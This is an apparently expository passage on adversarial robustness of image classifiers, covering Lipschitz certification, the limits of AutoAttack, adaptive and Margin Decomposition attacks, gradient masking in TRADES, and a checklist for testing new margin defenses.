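A stronger attack could lower the 53.56% that Lee and colleagues measured under PGD, but never below the certified 40.55%. An attack could succeed on a certified picture only if the certificate contained an error. Such an error could come from the estimate of L. The fast method that Tsuzuku and colleagues use in training approaches a layer's true constant from below, so it could give an L that is too small. For certification, they add an error term and repeat the estimate from many random starts. With 128 starts, the chance of an invalid bound is below one in a trillion. Rounding could also cause an error, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with this problem.

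A certificate covers only the norm and distance it was computed for. Brau and colleagues point out that it proves a prediction is stable but doesn't prove it is correct. Because a wrong prediction can be certified too, certified accuracy counts only the certified predictions that are correct.

### The price of a guarantee

The certified perturbations are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and an l2 perturbation of 108/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 2 levels out of 255. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74, about four times the certified 108/255. BRONet's certificates don't cover most perturbations of that size, and an l-infinity attack at 8/255 reduced the model's accuracy to 21.0%.

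Other methods certify l-infinity robustness directly, but with lower ordinary accuracy. The BRONet paper lists one of them, SABR, with 79.5% accuracy on unperturbed pictures and 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, these fall to 52.0% and 35.3%. At this larger limit, SABR's ordinary accuracy is about 34 points lower than that of Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Its certified accuracy is about 18 points lower than that network's robust accuracy, if AutoAttack's figure for the network is close to the truth.

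*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports a 7.5% gain in certified accuracy on MNIST over the best earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

### Do certified rates understate robustness?

A Lipschitz certificate is the distance to the boundary if the logit margin falls at its maximum rate the whole way. Suppose a two-class network's score has a maximum slope of 1 and equals 0.6 for some picture. The certificate is then 0.6. If the score falls at a slope of 1 for the first 0.3 and at 0.5 after that, the boundary in that direction is 0.9 away. Brau and colleagues show that the certificate equals the true distance only if the slope stays at its maximum, and some researchers now design classifiers with this property.

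Using the steepest slope near the picture instead of the steepest anywhere can tighten the certificate. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes an L that is valid only within a chosen radius, so the certificate can't extend beyond that radius. But Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that even with a perfect local L, DeepFool's perturbations on their ordinary network would still be about 1.8 times as long as the certificates.

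BRONet's certified accuracy may be well below its true robust accuracy. Its l2 certificates at 108/255 also cover l-infinity perturbations of up to 1.95/255, so at least 42.5% of images remain correctly classified under any such perturbation. An attack at 2/255 left 68.8% correctly classified. Loose certificates probably account for much of the 26-point gap, though the attack may also have missed some adversarial examples.

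However, looseness can't explain every low certified rate. SABR kept 35.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255, only 0.4 points above its certified figure, and Wong and Kolter's network had a gap of 1.4 points at 2/255. These networks are wrong or vulnerable on most of the pictures without a certificate. The BRONet paper argues that Lipschitz networks' restricted capacity also keeps them from learning large margins. A looser constraint might allow larger margins, but the certificates would be harder to compute or would prove less.

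## Is passing AutoAttack enough?

AutoAttack has so far given the most reliable robust accuracies for margin defenses without certificates, such as MMA and DyART. Its fixed settings make results comparable and keep evaluators from choosing weak settings. Newer l-infinity attacks have lowered AutoAttack's figures for the leading adversarially trained networks by less than one percentage point. But researchers have built an ensemble of networks whose accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble.

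### What an adaptive attack adds

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, although almost all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. On this view, AutoAttack can replace a careless evaluation, but a defense that passes it still needs to be tested with attacks designed for that defense.

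Their own attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. They kept each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complexity only when that failed, because it's easier to see why a simple attack isn't working.

The attacker first looks for the part of the defense that its claim depends on. In a margin defense, the obvious candidate is whatever the trainer used in place of the true margin. The Max-Mahalanobis defense relied on distances to class centers, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked those distances. MMA relies on an untargeted search for the nearest boundary point, so an attacker should try the classes that search might miss. GAIRAT relies on PGD step counts, so an attacker should use something other than PGD on the images with the highest counts.

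The attacker then needs a loss that the defense doesn't distort. Some losses are hard to optimize, such as cross-entropy on Atzmon and colleagues' network, where the gradient rounded to zero. Others are inconsistent, meaning a higher loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack. In the earlier GAIRAT example, cross-entropy was higher at a point the model classified correctly than at an adversarial example, so even a perfect optimizer would have chosen the wrong point. Tramèr and colleagues consider inconsistency the deeper problem.

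Evaluators also need to check that the attack optimizes the loss. If more steps, new starting points or a gradient-free search reach a higher loss than PGD did, PGD was stuck. If PGD reaches the highest loss anyone can find and the label still doesn't change, either the image is safe or the loss is inconsistent. Trying another loss can help tell which.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have kept breaking new defenses for more than a decade. It lists adversarial training among the few defenses that have withstood them, though this training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and gives little protection against other kinds of perturbation.

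### When one logit's gradient misleads the attack

Ma and colleagues showed that one logit's gradient can dominate an attack on the logit margin. These imbalanced gradients weaken the attack when raising the rival class's logit and lowering the true class's logit require opposite changes to the image.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount t between −2 and 2. The rival's logit is 2 − 2t. The true class's logit is 4 − 3t for t between −0.5 and 0.5, and it stays at 5.5 below that range and at 2.5 above it. Starting from t = 0, the attacker raises t because this lowers the true class's logit faster than the rival's. At t = 0.5, the true class's logit is 2.5 and the rival's is 1. Raising t further lowers only the rival's logit, so the attack gets stuck there and fails. If the attacker had tried only to increase the rival's logit, t would have gone down to −2, where the rival's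 logit is 6 and the true class's is 5.5.

The Margin Decomposition attack therefore works on the two logits separately before combining them. In a run of 100 steps, the attacker spends the first 20 either raising the highest rival logit or lowering the true one, switching between the two at each restart. For the other 80 steps, the attacker raises the difference, the rival logit minus the true one. Each stage starts with a step size of 2ε and gradually shrinks it to zero. A targeted version aims at each wrong class in turn, and an ensemble combines both versions with FAB and with APGD on cross-entropy.

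Ma and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table includes MMA-32 and MART, the two that come closest to margin methods:

| Network | PGD | Margin Decomposition, untargeted | AutoAttack | Margin Decomposition ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.54% | 52.51% |
| MART | 55.84% | 51.50% | 50.94% | 50.89% |
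| MMA-32 | 47.96% | 43.82% | 41.51% | 41.34% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% | 36.48% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |

The untargeted attack lowered robust accuracy by 4 points more than PGD on MMA-32 and by over 20 points more on the last two networks. But AutoAttack was stronger than this attack on all 17 networks. The ensemble never improved on AutoAttack by more than 0.4 points, and on MMA-32 their results were within 0.2 points of each other. Imbalanced gradients are thus mainly a danger to evaluators who rely on untargeted attacks.

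The number of networks counted as susceptible depends on the threshold. The six mentioned earlier are those on which Ma and colleagues' untargeted attack beat the best other untargeted attack by more than two points. A one-point threshold would give 14. A later version of the study, which compares the attack with a larger set of other attacks, uses the one-point threshold and counts 11 of 24 adversarially trained defenses as susceptible.

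One cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This makes the wrong classes' gradients small, so the true class's gradient dominates. When Ma and colleagues added strong label smoothing to ordinary training, accuracy rose from 0% to 10.86% under PGD but stayed at 0% under Margin Decomposition. Adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but lowered it slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, under Margin Decomposition.

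They suspect that MMA has a similar effect. It always pushes back the nearest part of the boundary, which may leave all nine other classes about equally far away. They didn't test this, and as explained earlier, the large drop in MMA-32's accuracy under targeted attacks is evidence against a dominant true-class gradient. Equal distances might explain the drop instead, since they make it easy for an untargeted attack to move toward the wrong class.

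The usual warning signs of masking don't reveal imbalanced gradients. The later version of the study checked for these signs on four badly affected networks, including the last two in the table. PGD beat the single-step FGSM, as it should, and broke every network when the perturbation had no limit. SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs, did no better than PGD. Testing 100,000 random points per picture also found no adversarial examples for pictures on which PGD had failed.

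### Where AutoAttack itself went wrong

The ensemble with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. The researchers put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoising network, on PGD examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one epoch.

Nothing in the design should hide gradients, since every layer is differentiable and the front end has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass. Yet 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percent. A variant of Athalye and colleagues' method, which substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients, then succeeded on nearly every image.

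Square Attack also partly worked. To defeat it, the researchers combined three such networks and picked one at random for every query. Because a different network may answer each time, the attacker can't tell whether the output moved closer to an error because of a change to the picture or a switch of network. The version with 90.8% accuracy used classifiers that had already been adversarially trained.

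AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and recommends its version for random defenses. The warning is easy to miss, though, and that version contains only gradient attacks, which this front end defeats. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized networks, so its figures for DyART and HAT don't have this problem. But an evaluator can accidentally make a network random by leaving it in training mode, where dropout switches off units at random.

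The researchers weren't proposing a defense, and their training recipe is unusual, but it worked every time they tried it, on three data sets and several architectures. Margin defenses, too, work mainly by changing the training, so a network with no suspicious components can still have severe masking. The researchers add that Tramèr and colleagues had already mentioned, without details, several models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated and whose accuracy under adaptive attacks was nearly zero.

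Masking can also appear by chance in a well-established method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks several times with identical settings and different random seeds. These are two of the runs:

| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
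| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD with DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

An evaluator who saw only the first two rows would choose the masked run. AutoAttack revealed that run's weakness, but almost entirely through Square Attack, since each of AutoAttack's gradient attacks left accuracy near 19%. In the regular run, Square Attack alone left accuracy 4 points higher than the full ensemble did. If Square Attack missed as many adversarial examples in the masked run, the gradient attacks would have caught few of them, so the true robust accuracy could be well below 10.42%.

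Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings and called a network masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten were masked when the TRADES penalty weight was 1, seven when it was 3, and none when it was 6. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes also made masking more likely. Some networks recovered later in training without intervention.

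The instability matters for margin methods that use the TRADES penalty, such as HAT and the better version of MAIL. A defender who tunes such a method on PGD accuracy and keeps the best run will tend to select networks with masked gradients.

### How much newer attacks find

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose the attacks. Starting with an empty ensemble, the program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and ran them unchanged on 45 defenses from RobustBench. They found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before for 29 of the defenses, and an existing ensemble did better on only one.

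Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, kept the two stages of Margin Decomposition but replaced the logits with probabilities. Their attack raises

p_max − p_y,

the highest wrong class's probability minus the true class's. Combined with targeted APGD, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 leading RobustBench networks they tried, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The improvement was only 0.02 to 0.15 points, but the combination took a quarter of AutoAttack's running time.

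They also ran 17 attacks together on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. This lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.99 points for one network, a mixed classifier, and by 0.07 to 0.18 points for the others. Scionis and colleagues' minimum-norm ensembles improved on AutoAttack by more in l2.

The probability loss may do worse on networks with very large logits. With two classes, its gradient is

2 p₁ p₂ (∇z₂ − ∇z₁),

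where class 1 is the true class. Like the cross-entropy gradient, it shrinks toward zero as the logit gap grows, so it would have failed on Atzmon and colleagues' network for the same reason. The leading networks on RobustBench evidently don't have this problem, but a new margin defense might.

Errors of about 0.15 points are too small to erase DyART's 1.5-point lead over adversarial training, but they could reverse its 0.1-point lead over TRADES at 8/255, which was measured in a different setting. Both conclusions assume that AutoAttack is about as accurate for DyART as for the networks in these studies, which nobody has shown.

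The choice of test pictures may matter more than these refinements. Xie and colleagues attacked five leading ImageNet networks on a million pictures from the web. Because these pictures had no correct labels, they counted how many predictions the attack failed to change. That share fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the web pictures. Many web pictures may not show any of ImageNet's classes, so the networks were probably less sure of them even before the attack. The drop is still far larger than any difference between good attacks.

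### Testing a new margin defense

After running AutoAttack, a defender can use the following tests to look for the failures described so far. An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

1. Run PGD with several losses, including cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR, and with several step sizes. This detects a loss that the defense distorts, as on Atzmon and colleagues' network. Adding Margin Decomposition detects imbalanced gradients.
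2. Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, then multiply them by 10, and repeat the cross-entropy attack each time. If accuracy falls, the original attack missed adversarial examples. Dividing exposes gradients that round to zero, and multiplying exposed GAIRAT's weakness.
3. Aim at each wrong class in turn. This detects attacks that head for the wrong rival, as they did on MMA-32.
4. Run an attack that uses only the network's outputs, such as Square Attack. If it breaks pictures that the gradient attacks couldn't, those attacks failed there, as in the masked TRADES run. Send the same picture through the network twice first, because this test is unreliable if the outputs differ.
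5. Run several minimum-norm attacks and plot robust accuracy at every ε. This detects a gain at one limit that comes with losses at others.
6. Raise ε to the full pixel range, where an attacker can turn any picture into any other. Accuracy should then be zero, and if it isn't, the attack is broken. This catches only gross errors, since PGD passed it on networks whose robustness at 8/255 it overstated by more than 20 points.
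7. Plant a weakness in the network and check that the attack finds it.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised the planted weakness test, which gives the model a new last layer that guarantees an adversarial example near every picture. For most defenses, they trained this layer to separate 999 random points inside the allowed region from one point at a corner of it, and placed the new boundary very close to the corner point. They also matched the new logits to the range of the old ones, so that if very large logits make an attack fail on the original model, it fails the test too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures.

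Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guessing then succeeds about as often, passing is no evidence that the attack is strong. If no version gives the attack a near-perfect score, the evaluator shouldn't trust the attack.

The original evaluations of both feature-space defenses, prototype conformity and Max-Mahalanobis, failed this test. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder on the prototype conformity network, the original PGD attack and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB always succeeded. FAB was also the strongest of the three against the defense itself, reducing its robust accuracy to 0.71%.

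The test can also expose programming errors. Another defense had a published robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the batch-normalization statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test and cut the defense's robust accuracy to about 1%.

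But a flawed evaluation can pass this test. One passed even though its attack moved inputs away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, and so corrected some of the network's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified network always predicts the right label before the attack. The modified network also has only two classes, so an untargeted attack can't pursue the wrong one. An attack that overestimates MMA-32's robustness because it pursues the wrong class could still find every planted example.
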